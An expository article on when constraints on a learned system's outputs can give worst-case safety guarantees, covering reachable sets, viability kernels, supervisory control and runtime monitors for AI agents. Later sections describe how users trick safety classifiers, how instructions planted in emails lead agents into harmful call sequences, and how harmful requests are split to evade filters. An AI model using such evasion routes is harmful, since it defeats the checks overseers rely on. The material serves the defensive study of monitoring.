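# Worst-case guarantees from constraints on the outputs of learned systems

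## What does it mean to guarantee safety by constraining outputs?

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that steers a car from camera images and the language model behind a chatbot. Such a system has no hand-written rules that someone could read to check that it will never do something dangerous. Many safety measures therefore act on the system's outputs. Developers train it to produce bad outputs less often, filter what it produces, or forbid certain outputs altogether. Only some of these measures can support a *worst-case guarantee*, which is a proved statement that holds for every input in a stated set, even if an adversary picks the input.

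### The loop of state, input and output

Engineers describe a system of this sort as a loop. At each step, the *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings that determines what can happen next. The system receives an input, usually a partial view of that state, and emits an *output*, such as a control signal, a piece of a word, a whole text, or a call to other software. The output helps determine the next state, and the loop repeats.

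In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small neural networks to steer a simulated car. Five times a second, the network takes an image from the front camera and returns a steering angle, while a conventional controller holds the speed at 8.94 metres per second (20 miles per hour). The car travels about 1.8 metres between commands. The car's state includes its position, its heading, and the light and weather around it. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide with its mirrors, so the car's centre can be 0.668 metres from the lane's centre before part of the car crosses a line.

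A language model goes round the same loop with text in place of a road. It works with a fixed vocabulary of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text. This goes on until the draw produces a special end-of-text token or the response reaches its length limit. The probability of a whole response y₁, y₂, …, y_L to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

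Pr(y₁ … y_L | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

The same prompt can therefore give a different response on every run. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) represent the possible responses as a tree that branches at each token, with one branch for each entry in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, too many to check one by one.

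Here the state is the text so far, and each output is added to it. This makes a language model a dynamical system, the engineering term for anything whose state changes according to a rule. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that has grown out of this comparison. The two examples differ in that the danger of a steering angle always depends on where the car is, while a text can be harmful in itself. But when a language model operates other software, the danger of its outputs also depends on the circumstances, as it does for the car. The same command to delete a folder may clear out unneeded files or destroy important ones.

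### Unsafe states, reachable sets and support

An *unsafe state* is one that the safety requirement forbids. For the car, this is any state in which its middle is more than 0.668 metres off centre. For text, Nazeri and colleagues require the set of harmful responses to include every continuation of a harmful response. Later sentences cannot undo the harm, just as a robot that has hit an obstacle cannot undo the collision by driving well afterwards.

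The *reachable set* contains every state a system can reach from a given set of starting points and inputs. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) defines it for a system controlled by a neural network. X₀ is the set of possible initial states, X₁ contains every state that can follow one step later, and so on up to X_k. The system is safe over k steps if no state in any of these sets violates the safety requirement. Computing the sets exactly is usually too hard, so researchers compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the real one. If the larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the system is safe. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) uses this approach to verify its example controller over the time interval from 0 to 10. Such a method is *sound*, meaning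 that it never declares an unsafe system safe if its assumptions hold, though it can flag a safe system as potentially unsafe.

When a system draws its outputs at random, the set of outputs that can occur, meaning those with a probability above zero, is called the *support*. The last step of an ordinary language model, a function called softmax, turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. No power of e is zero, so every token gets some probability at every step and, rounding aside, the support contains every string of tokens up to the length limit. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) states that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability.

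Failing to see an output is weak evidence that it lies outside the support. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt at two values of the *temperature*, a parameter that controls how likely the model is to choose unlikely tokens. They observed no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Changing the temperature rescales the probabilities without changing the support, so the harmful responses were possible at both values.

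The possible outputs depend on whoever writes the input as well as on chance. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) removes chance by assuming that the program always takes the most probable token. The reachable set then consists of the outputs a user can produce by adding words to a fixed text, such as a developer's instructions. An engineer who calls an output reachable should specify which choices an adversary makes and which are left to chance.

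### Three kinds of constraint on outputs

A *training penalty* lowers the reward a model gets for bad outputs during training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the one OpenAI used for GPT-5. Two automatic graders rate each response between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and the reward is the product h · s. A severe violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A borderline response with s = 0.5 gets half the reward it would get with s = 1. Training then shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards. Some failures remain, though the paper reports that they are less severe than under the older method of training models to refuse. The penalty applies only during training, not to the responses that users receive.

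An *output filter* is a program that reads an output and passes, blocks or replaces it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter around the language model Claude Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check for requests in dangerous areas of biology and for harmful outputs. When a classifier flags something, the user's request goes to a model with weaker biological abilities. Anthropic at first accepted a great many false alarms on harmless content in order to miss less harmful content, and an update in August 2026 cut the number of biology-related diversions by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, users can sometimes trick them, and none of the model's safeguards is a perfect defence alone.

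A *hard rule* makes certain outputs impossible. The simplest example is a rule about format, such as requiring a model's output to be in JSON, a standard notation for data, with particular fields in particular places so that other software can read it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a program that works out, after each token, which tokens could come next without breaking the required format, and sets the probability of all others to zero. On OpenAI's test of complicated formats, the model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the rule added. Training only made invalid outputs less likely, whereas the rule gives them zero probability, so the model can't produce them however many times it is run.

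Even so, Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of a similar feature, lists cases where the output may not match the format: the model refuses the request, the response is cut off at its length limit, or a fixed value comes back with different capitalization. The token-by-token rule also cannot enforce numerical limits. If a developer requires a number of at least 100, the rule ensures only that it is a whole number, and some versions of the developer's software then use an output filter to check the finished response against the limit. A valid format also does not make the contents true, as OpenAI notes of its own version.

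### The three parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee is about a property, covers a set of inputs, and depends on assumptions about the world. Ghalan and colleagues state all three explicitly enough that their work can serve as an example.

The property to be verified is that the car stays in its lane in fog, at night and in low sun. At each of 133 points along an urban road, one input image was taken in clear conditions and one in, say, fog. The analysis considers every blend of the two, from 0% fog to 100%, and the strength can differ from point to point. Trying just ten strengths at each point would take 10¹³³ combinations. A method called bound propagation covers every possible blend by passing the whole range of images through the network's layers and computing a range that the steering cannot leave.

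The assumptions come in when they convert steering into metres. At speed v, a small steering error Δδ that lasts for T seconds moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by about

y = v² T² Δδ / (2L)

Setting y to 0.668 metres gives a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees. This assumes a constant speed, a simplified model of how cars turn, and a value of T (1.85 seconds) that Ghalan and colleagues fitted on a different road, a highway. They also compare the tolerance with the average error along the road, reasoning that brief errors in opposite directions cancel.

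For a network trained only on clear images, the average error was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun, so a check at full strength would have passed both. The worst errors came at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. Ghalan and colleagues think this explains why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, and consider it a good argument for covering every strength. But those laps took place at full strength, where the computed error was within the tolerance, which suggests that staying within the tolerance is not enough to keep the car in its lane. Even if the calculation about the network is correct, the step from steering angles to lane position can fail.

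With text, the difficulty tends to start earlier, with defining the property to be guaranteed. Nobody has a complete formal definition of "harmful". *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a response satisfies a requirement. It uses a fixed checking program in place of a definition, and states that its guarantees are relative to that program. If the program misses a harmful response, the bounds count that response as satisfying the requirement. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a method for steering a language model away from unsafe text, has no worst-case guarantee for a similar reason. Such a guarantee would need a classifier that matched the real safety of the text for all possible prompts and responses.

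### Worst case, mixed and average

Guarantees also differ in what they promise about the inputs they cover. Let X be the set of covered inputs.

- Worst-case form: for every x in X, no unsafe output can occur.
- Mixed form: for every x in X, the probability of an unsafe output is at most ε.
- Average form: when x comes at random from a distribution D, the probability of an unsafe output is at most ε.

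The same three forms apply to unsafe states. For networks without randomness, the usual goal is the worst-case form, a proof that every input meeting one condition gives an output meeting another. Such a proof shows that the unsafe output is impossible under the stated assumptions, not merely improbable.

The mixed form suits systems affected by both an adversary and chance. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, give the example of a water tank. Rainfall is random with a known distribution, while monthly demand is unknown but lies between a and b. To bound the chance that the tank runs dry within six months, they keep the rain random and set demand to b every month. To bound the chance of an overflow, they set demand to a. They call a system *p-safe* if it avoids the unsafe states with probability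 at least 1 − p. Nazeri and colleagues seek a bound on the harm from one particular prompt, which is the mixed form with a single input in X.

The average form of the guarantee requires someone to choose the distribution D. Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts from a distribution of adversarial instructions wrapped around the same request, and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of that distribution was risky for every model and task they tried. The figure could be quite different under another distribution.

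The randomness in a guarantee can come from the training data instead of the inputs. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) built an algorithm that learns to predict students' grades and ensures, with about 95% probability, that its average errors for men and women stay within 0.05 of each other. The remaining 5% is the chance that training produces a predictor that is biased for as long as it is used, not the share of students for whom the predictor goes wrong. Thomas and colleagues also say that machine learning cannot, in general, guarantee the complete absence of undesirable behaviour. That seems right for a property such as bias, which shows up only in data, but too strong for one that a program can enforce token by token.

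Two made-up systems show how much the forms can differ. The first has a million possible inputs, and it always fails on exactly one of them and never on the rest. If inputs arrive uniformly at random, its failure rate is one in a million, but its worst case is certain failure, and anyone who knows the bad input can cause it. The second system fails at random with probability one in a million, whatever the input. Its average failure rate is the same, but the mixed form holds with ε at one in a million, and an adversary gains nothing by searching for a special input. An adversary who can keep trying will still get a failure eventually, because small risks add up over many attempts.

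A bound on the average failure rate implies a weak bound for each input. If the average failure rate is at most ε, the failure probability on an input x is at most ε / D(x), where D(x) is the probability that x occurs. In the example with the single bad input, ε and D(x) are both one in a million, so the bound is 1 and excludes nothing. The bound is weakest for rare inputs, and an adversary will look for failures among those.

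Tests of language models mostly provide evidence about average behavior and little about any single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) observes that evaluators often draw one output per prompt, and that even hundreds are probably too few. Yuan and colleagues drew four outputs for each of roughly 9,000 prompts. If a prompt had a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, four draws would include at least one about 4% of the time.

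### Two meanings of "reachable"

Critics of output-level constraints sometimes object that unsafe states "remain reachable", which can mean reachable with the constraint in force or reachable without it. Only the first defeats a guarantee. A classifier that misses some harmful outputs, for example, leaves those outputs reachable even while it is in use. The second is true of nearly every language model, by the softmax argument above, but it doesn't undermine a guarantee about the constrained model. A format rule can guarantee that a model never produces a stray bracket while the rule is in force, even though the same model could produce one at any moment without it.

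What a limit on outputs guarantees depends on which states count as unsafe, as comma.ai's driver-assistance system openpilot shows. A neural network predicts where the car should go, and separate code limits the commands that reach the steering and brakes. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, on the company's blog, states that none of the system's functional safety depends on the network. The limits are hard rules, but according to the company's documentation page *Safety*, a car at maximum steering can still move one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. In the lane that Ghalan and colleagues simulated, with 0.668 metres to spare, the car could therefore cross the line in less than 0.9 seconds without breaking the limits. Comma.ai does not claim otherwise. It requires that the car never change course too quickly for the driver to react, and an attentive driver has to prevent lane departures.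 A limit on the size of a steering command can meet that requirement without using the car's position. A rule that excluded lane departures would need the position as well, and would have to keep the car inside an *invariant set*, a set of states that it never leaves once inside.

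## When can a rule on outputs keep a system out of unsafe states?

A car is heading straight for a wall 30 metres away at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. Even at full braking it needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the wall after 2 seconds, still moving at 10 metres per second. If the car can't steer around the wall, no rule on its outputs can prevent this, because every output it could still produce leads to a crash. The rule would have had to intervene earlier, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

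### The rule that works for the car

Let d be the car's distance to the wall, v its speed and b its strongest braking. A state is unsafe if d is below zero, meaning the car has hit the wall. The controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds.

A rule that checks only the car's next position can let it hit the wall at full speed. Such a rule allows a command if the car will not be past the wall when the next command is due. At 30 metres from the wall, holding the speed at 20 metres per second brings the car to about 28 metres, so the rule allows it. It allows the same command at 28 metres, at 26, and so on until the car hits the wall. Braking from the start would at least have halved the impact speed.

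An earlier move made the crash unavoidable. At 41 metres from the wall, the car could still have stopped with a metre to spare, but it held its speed for another 0.1 seconds and reached 39 metres, a metre too close to stop in time. The next-position rule allowed that move because being 39 metres from the wall is not itself unsafe.

A better rule takes the stopping distance into account. A car that brakes at b needs v/b seconds to stop, and its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. It stops in time if that distance is no more than d, which gives

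v² ≤ 2bd

The rule should allow a command only if the next state satisfies this inequality. At 41 metres, holding the speed would lead to v² = 400 and 2bd = 390, so the rule blocks it. Full braking leads to 19.5 metres per second at 39.025 metres, where v² is 380.25 and 2bd is 390.25, so the rule allows it.

This rule always allows at least one command. For every metre the car travels under full braking, v² and 2bd both fall by 2b, so the gap between them stays the same. A car that satisfies the inequality now can therefore keep satisfying it until it stops. The rule restricts the car very little when it is far from the wall. At 100 metres, it allows speeds of up to 31 metres per second.

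### The largest set that a rule can hold

The states with v² ≤ 2bd are an example of a *controlled invariant set*. The general definition also allows for disturbances, which are influences on the next state that the rule does not choose, such as wind or a wet road. According to *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020), a set C of safe states is controlled invariant if

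for every state x in C, there is a permitted output u such that, for every possible disturbance w, the next state f(x, u, w) is in C.

The function f is the system's dynamics, which give the next state. The order of the phrases matters because the system has to commit to an output before it knows the disturbance, so a single output must work against every possible disturbance. If the road may be wet and full braking slows the car by anywhere from 3 to 5 metres per second each second, the rule has to use 3. The stopping distance from 20 metres per second then grows from 40 metres to about 67.

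The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. Any state in the union belongs to at least one of the two sets, and an output that keeps the system in that set also keeps it in the union. The same holds for any number of sets, so there is a single largest controlled invariant set within the safe states. This set is called the *viability kernel* in viability theory, a branch of mathematics that *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) traces to Aubin's work of 1991. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* (Frankowska and Quincampoix, 1990) points out that control theorists were studying the same sets under the name of controlled invariance. Blanchini reviews that literature in *Set invariance in control* (1999).

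A rule on outputs can keep a system out of the unsafe states forever if and only if the system starts in the viability kernel. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, proved a version of this for systems with disturbances.

If the state is in the kernel, the rule can allow only those outputs that keep the next state in the kernel whatever the disturbance. By definition, there is always at least one. Conversely, suppose some rule keeps the system safe forever from a state x. Its first output must lead only to states from which the system can still be kept safe. Otherwise, an adversary could pick a disturbance that leads to some other state and from there force the system into an unsafe one. So the states from which safety is possible form a controlled invariant set, and the kernel contains all of them, including x.

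Bertsekas also showed that if some rule keeps the system out of unsafe states, then so does one that doesn't change over time and depends only on the current state, provided that the state is known exactly.

Outside the kernel, no rule on outputs can keep the system out of unsafe states. The car at 30 metres is already outside the kernel, although it is not yet in an unsafe state. A safety requirement that lists only collisions omits all such states, so they have to be computed separately.

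### Finding the kernel by elimination

The standard method starts with all the safe states and throws out the ones that cannot be held:

- K₀ is the set of safe states.
- Kᵢ₊₁ contains the states of Kᵢ from which some output keeps every possible next state in Kᵢ.
- When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the kernel.

Take a made-up delivery drone that flies out over water. It has five safe states and one unsafe one, "in the water".

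| State | Output | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Base | wait | base |
| Base | fly out | shore |
| Shore | turn back | base |
| Shore | fly on | bay |
| Bay | turn back | shore, or low battery if there is a headwind |
| Bay | fly on | open sea |
| Open sea | turn back | low battery |
| Open sea | fly on | in the water |
| Low battery | either | in the water |

The first round removes "low battery", since both outputs there end in the water. The second removes "open sea", because turning back now leads to a removed state. The bay survives that round because flying on leads to "open sea", which was still in the set when the round began. The third round removes the bay, since flying on now leads to a removed state and turning back might too. The fourth round removes nothing, so the kernel consists of the base and the shore. Within the kernel, the resulting rule blocks only one output,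 flying on from the shore, at least three moves before the drone could end up in the water.

With finitely many states the method always finishes, because each round either removes a state or is the last. After n rounds, the set Kₙ contains the states from which the system can stay safe for n more steps. For the car at 20 metres per second, n rounds remove every distance shorter than 2n − n²/40 metres, which is how far it travels in n steps of full braking. One round removes distances below 1.975 metres, and ten rounds remove those below 17.5. After 20 rounds the threshold is exactly 30 metres, so a rule that looked two seconds ahead would still accept the doomed car. If 20 metres per second is the top speed, the sets stop changing after 40 rounds, with the threshold at 40 metres.

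Stopping early is therefore dangerous. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* explains that the sets Kₙ approach the kernel from above, so they may contain states outside it, while any controlled invariant set approximates the kernel from below. An engineer who runs out of computing time is better off with a small set that is known to be controlled invariant than with a larger Kₙ, even after many rounds.

With infinitely many states, the method can fail to remove a state from which every path becomes unsafe. For example, a starting state might have one output for every whole number n, where output n leads into a corridor that ends in an unsafe state after n steps. No round removes the starting state, because some corridor is always long enough to outlast that round. Bertsekas gives a numerical example of the same kind of failure and proves that it can't happen under a condition called compactness, which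 finite sets always meet. Frankowska and Quincampoix show that the natural continuous-time version of the method, which removes only the boundary points where the system must leave the set, often achieves nothing, because taking the closure of what remains puts those points back. They instead remove a small ball around each such point and prove that the result converges to the kernel.

For a real vehicle the method needs further approximation. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) calls the exact algorithm impossible to implement, because it operates on arbitrary sets, and replaces the continuous states with a grid. The result converges to the true kernel as the grid gets finer, but *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a kernel computed at any particular spacing may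 include unsafe states. For example, on a grid with points every 5 metres, a car at 39 metres is rounded to 40 and wrongly counted as safe. Rounding distances down and speeds up would avoid that error, but the car would sometimes brake unnecessarily.

### When the rule can only block events

Many systems change abruptly at events such as a machine starting or a message arriving, and are easier to describe by the order of those events than by positions and speeds. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham (1989) survey their theory of how to control such systems. The system can produce certain sequences of events, and the designer chooses which to permit. A *supervisor* observes the events so far and blocks some of the events that could come next. Some events can't be blocked, since a factory can decide not to start a machine but can't prevent every breakdown.

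A supervisor that allows exactly the permitted sequences exists if and only if two conditions hold. Every beginning of a permitted sequence must itself be permitted. The permitted behaviour must also be *controllable*, meaning that if a permitted sequence can continue with an event the supervisor cannot block, the longer sequence is permitted too.

Suppose a software agent saves files in a folder, and a separate program uploads the folder to a public website at times the supervisor doesn't control. No secret file may go online. The set of all event sequences that meet this requirement includes one where the agent saves a secret file and deletes it before the next upload. This set is not controllable, because the upload may come right after the save. The supervisor therefore has to block the save, even though saving a file publishes nothing. If it could also pause the uploads, it could let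 the agent save the file and delete it before they resume.

When the permitted behaviour is not controllable, it always has a largest controllable part, for the same reason that there is a largest controlled invariant set. Ramadge and Wonham find this part with a similar elimination procedure, which takes at most m · n rounds if the model of the system has m states and the model of the permitted behaviour has n. The result may allow little useful behaviour. For example, if a machine can break down whenever it is running, the largest controllable behaviour without breakdowns is never to start it.

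Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can shut every door except one, which lets the cat pass between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. The supervisor must also prevent the cat from being in room 1 while the mouse is in room 3, because the cat could walk through the door that can't be shut. If the cat leaves its starting room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and closes the cat's way to it. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into only the rooms from which it can return.

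*Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), a historical review, uses the word "supervisor" rather than "controller" because a supervisor prevents events and does not force them, although the theory can represent forcing too. An output filter that only blocks outputs is enough only if doing nothing is safe. The cat stays where it is when the doors close, but a car keeps rolling towards the wall when a filter deletes its commands. If doing nothing is unsafe, the rule has to replace the bad output with a safe one, which exists only when the system is inside the kernel.

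The main practical obstacle is the number of states. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, states. Each additional five-state machine multiplies that number by five.

### When the disturbances are random

So far, the possibility of a headwind has been enough to rule out the bay. Suppose instead that a headwind occurs on each trip back from the bay with probability 0.1, independently of other trips. A drone in the bay can turn back to the shore and, if it gets there, never fly out again. Its best chance of staying out of the water forever is therefore 0.9. From the base or the shore the best chance is 1, and from the open sea it is 0.

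*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe set for each such level. Let S(δ) be the set of states from which some rule keeps the system safe forever with probability at least δ. For the drone, S(1) contains the base and the shore, and S(0.9) also contains the bay. Outside S(1), every rule has some chance of failure.

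In a model with finitely many states, S(1) is the viability kernel, with every disturbance of non-zero probability counted as possible. This is because any failure takes a finite number of steps, and if each step has non-zero probability, so does the whole path. The elimination method can therefore find S(1) knowing only which disturbances have non-zero probability, not how likely each one is.

Omidi and colleagues computed these sets for a motor meant to keep a pendulum within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of vertical and turning no faster than 0.6 radians per second. At 0.3 radians, gravity accelerates the pendulum outwards at about 2.9 radians per second squared, and the motor can push back with at most 3. That is enough to counter gravity alone, but not always enough when a random disturbance of up to 0.75 is added. S(1) is a region in the middle of the permitted range. It is surrounded by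 a band where the best possible chance of staying in range is between 0 and 1. At the corners, where the pendulum is already leaning and swinging outwards, the motor cannot keep it in range.

This result depends on the limit of 0.75, where Omidi and colleagues cut off a normal distribution. Without the cut-off, an enormous push would be possible at every step, though extremely unlikely, and S(1) would be empty. They also estimated the pendulum's movements from 100 random draws for each combination of state and motor command, and rounded the outcomes to a grid. Their guarantees apply to the resulting finite model and, as they note, do not automatically carry over to the pendulum. A common shortcut that gives less weight to the distant future wrongly counted some states outside S(1) as safe.

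A level below 1 is harder to enforce than it looks because risk accumulates. A rule that let the drone enter any state in S(0.9) would let it visit the bay repeatedly. After seven trips it would more likely than not be in the water, and in the long run it would certainly end up there. To keep the risk over the drone's whole future at 10%, the rule must account for risk already taken and allow no more after the first trip, which uses the full 10%.

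Omidi and colleagues found that memory matters in a similar way when the system also has a goal. In one of their examples, the system can keep trying until it succeeds or fails, and it fails with probability, say, 0.2. If the permitted probability of failure is 0.16, a rule with the same chance of trying at every step can't try at all, because it would eventually reach an outcome and fail with probability 0.2. A rule that tosses a weighted coin once at the start, and then either keeps trying (with probability 0.8) or never tries, fails with probability 0.16 and succeeds with probability 0.64.

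A stricter safety requirement can make a system much less useful. In another of their simulations, a ship crosses a windy river towards a port, with an island in the way and a shallow patch where it can anchor. When the ship must stay safe with probability 0.95, the best rule anchors it permanently 87% of the time and gets it to port 8% of the time. When the required probability is 0.65, the best rule never anchors it permanently. The ship then reaches port 67% of the time, and hits the island or leaves the permitted part of the river the other 33%.

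### What the rule has to know

The command "hold your speed" is harmless at 100 metres and fatal at 41, so a rule has to depend on the state as well as the output. To work throughout the kernel, a rule on commands alone would have to forbid every command that is dangerous in any state there. When v² equals 2bd exactly, full braking is the only safe command for a moving car, so such a rule would allow only full braking, and the car would never go anywhere. Wonham and colleagues similarly note that a supervisor can often meet its requirement trivially by blocking everything it can, which is why the theory's goal is the least restrictive solution.

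Format rules for language models can exclude malformed text by constraining outputs because the whole state, the text so far, is available to the rule, and the effect of each token on it is known exactly. For these rules, the length limit on a response is the equivalent of the wall. If ten brackets are open, each needs its own closing token, and only five tokens are left, the document can't be completed. A rule that checks only whether the next token fits the format is like the rule that checks the car's next position. To exclude unfinished documents, it would have to count the tokens left and start closing brackets in time.

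Often the rule has only partial information about the state. If the distance to the wall is known only to within 5 metres, the rule can use the shortest possible distance and brake early. No such remedy exists if a car must swerve left in one state and right in another, and the two look the same in fog. Both states may lie in the kernel, yet no rule that relies on the camera is safe in both. The same problem arises for supervisors that observe only some events. Wonham and colleagues report that in general there is no single least restrictive solution in this setting. They also report that even when a suitable behaviour is known, constructing a supervisor for it can take more than polynomial time, on the usual assumption that P and NP differ.

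The rule also depends on the dynamics and a list of possible disturbances. Shields, barrier functions and other methods for enforcing safety while a learned controller runs all require some version of this knowledge. A longer list makes the guarantee stronger and the kernel smaller. If the list includes complete brake failure, b is zero and the kernel contains only stationary cars.

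## Which unsafe outputs can a filter catch?

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its files and send email, but doesn't want it to send any email after reading a confidential file. A *monitor*, a program that watches another program's actions as they happen, can enforce this rule with one bit of memory. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent reads a confidential file. If the agent tries to send an email while the bit is 1, the monitor stops the agent. An output filter is a monitor that watches outputs, so the limits on monitors also apply to filters.

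### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if its only power is to stop the program. Firewalls and many security mechanisms in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the current run so far, but no information about what the program will do next or would have done with other inputs. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

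- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- If the beginning of a run breaks the rule, no continuation can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a rule a *safety property*. The ban on email after reading a confidential file is one, because later good behaviour can't undo the forbidden email. A promise that everyone who asks for a resource eventually gets it is not a safety property. However long someone has waited, the resource may still arrive, so a monitor can never declare the promise broken.

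Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, because if nobody may wait more than 60 seconds, the violation happens when the 60 seconds run out. Stopping the program still doesn't enforce the rule because, as Schneider points out, the clock keeps running. A monitor could enforce a limit of 60 program steps, since a stopped program takes no more steps, but the person would still be waiting.

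Monitors with more powers can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the run already obeys the rule.

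A monitor can enforce the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment by holding back each payment while telling the program that it has gone through. If the program then sends the confirmation, the monitor releases both. Otherwise, it never releases the payment. This method works for any rule if doing nothing obeys it, a computer can check whether a beginning of a run obeys it, and an endless run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do.

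A monitor that holds back a program's output until every opened file has been closed fails if the program always opens its next file before closing the previous one. The program obeys the rule that every opened file must eventually be closed, but some file is always open, so the monitor would hold everything back forever.

A monitor also can't hold back an action when the program needs the action's effect to continue. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. If an agent has to read a supplier's reply, the monitor must send the agent's message before it can check what the agent does with the reply.

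*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) treats irreversible actions, such as sending email and moving money, as normal for AI agents. Ray's filter decides before each action whether to allow, block or replace it. Even if it never misjudges an action, it can be both sound and transparent only for safety properties. It cannot be both for the payment rule, because if it allows a payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it blocks the payment, it alters a run that might have obeyed the rule.

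A chatbot's filter works better if it can hold back the whole response until the model has finished. If users see each word as the model produces it, the filter can cut the response short but can't undo their having seen the earlier words.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

Many rules about secrets don't meet the condition that a rule must judge each run by itself. Suppose an agent knows whether its company is planning a merger, and answers a journalist's question with "I can't discuss that". The answer is harmless if the agent gives it whatever the company's plans are, but reveals the secret if the agent gives it only when a merger is coming. A monitor that sees one conversation can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in what the agent would have said if the plans had been different.

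*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on the whole set of a system's possible runs. In one of its examples, a system prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, and nothing determines which of the three it chooses. It can print either 0 or 1 whatever h is, so its possible outputs don't depend on h. A system that always prints h leaks the secret, even though the original system could have printed the same output.

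An output filter could turn the original system into the one that prints only h by blocking every other output, perhaps as a check on accuracy. Blocking more runs can never break a safety property, but it can create a leak. Even the original system protects the secret only in a weak sense. If it chose among its three options with equal probability, it would print h two times out of three, and anyone who could rerun it would soon work out the secret.

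A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as the ban on email after reading a confidential file. The ban keeps the file's contents out of later emails, but it also blocks harmless ones.

### Harm spread over several outputs

One of Ray's examples is an assistant that may transfer money up to a daily limit for each recipient. Say the limit is $1,000. A filter that checks each transfer separately will pass four $300 transfers to the same recipient in one day, totaling $1,200. If the filter keeps a running total for each recipient and day, it will block the fourth transfer. The limit on the total is a safety property, so a monitor with enough memory can enforce it exactly.

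A filter that totals payments by account can still let one person receive too much. Someone with ten accounts could receive $900 in each on the same day without breaking the limit. To catch this, the filter would have to total payments by person, which requires knowing who owns each account.

Many defences for agents keep no totals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers several that check one tool call or one prompt at a time. It also describes how an instruction planted in an email or web page can lead an agent into a harmful sequence of individually ordinary calls. The paper tests monitors for rules about the order, timing and contents of several calls. Such rules can separate harmful sequences from harmless ones more finely, but they depend on a record of past events, and an attacker can write into parts of that record.

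Harmful text can be divided up too. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues on splitting a harmful request into several harmless-looking ones and combining the answers. A running total of dangerous knowledge is much harder to define than one of dollars, and a filter can't keep one if the person spreads the questions over several companies' models.

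### Programs that no checker can clear

Agents often write programs, and a filter may have to decide from the code alone whether a program is safe to run. Rice's theorem limits what such a filter can do. If a requirement concerns only what a program does, and some programs meet it and others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it meets the requirement.

No filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether it would ever perform some forbidden action. Given any program M, one can write a new program that runs M with no outside effects and performs the forbidden action if M ever finishes. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A filter that was right about every program could therefore determine whether any given M finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

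*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without a violation, but this does not prove that later steps are safe.

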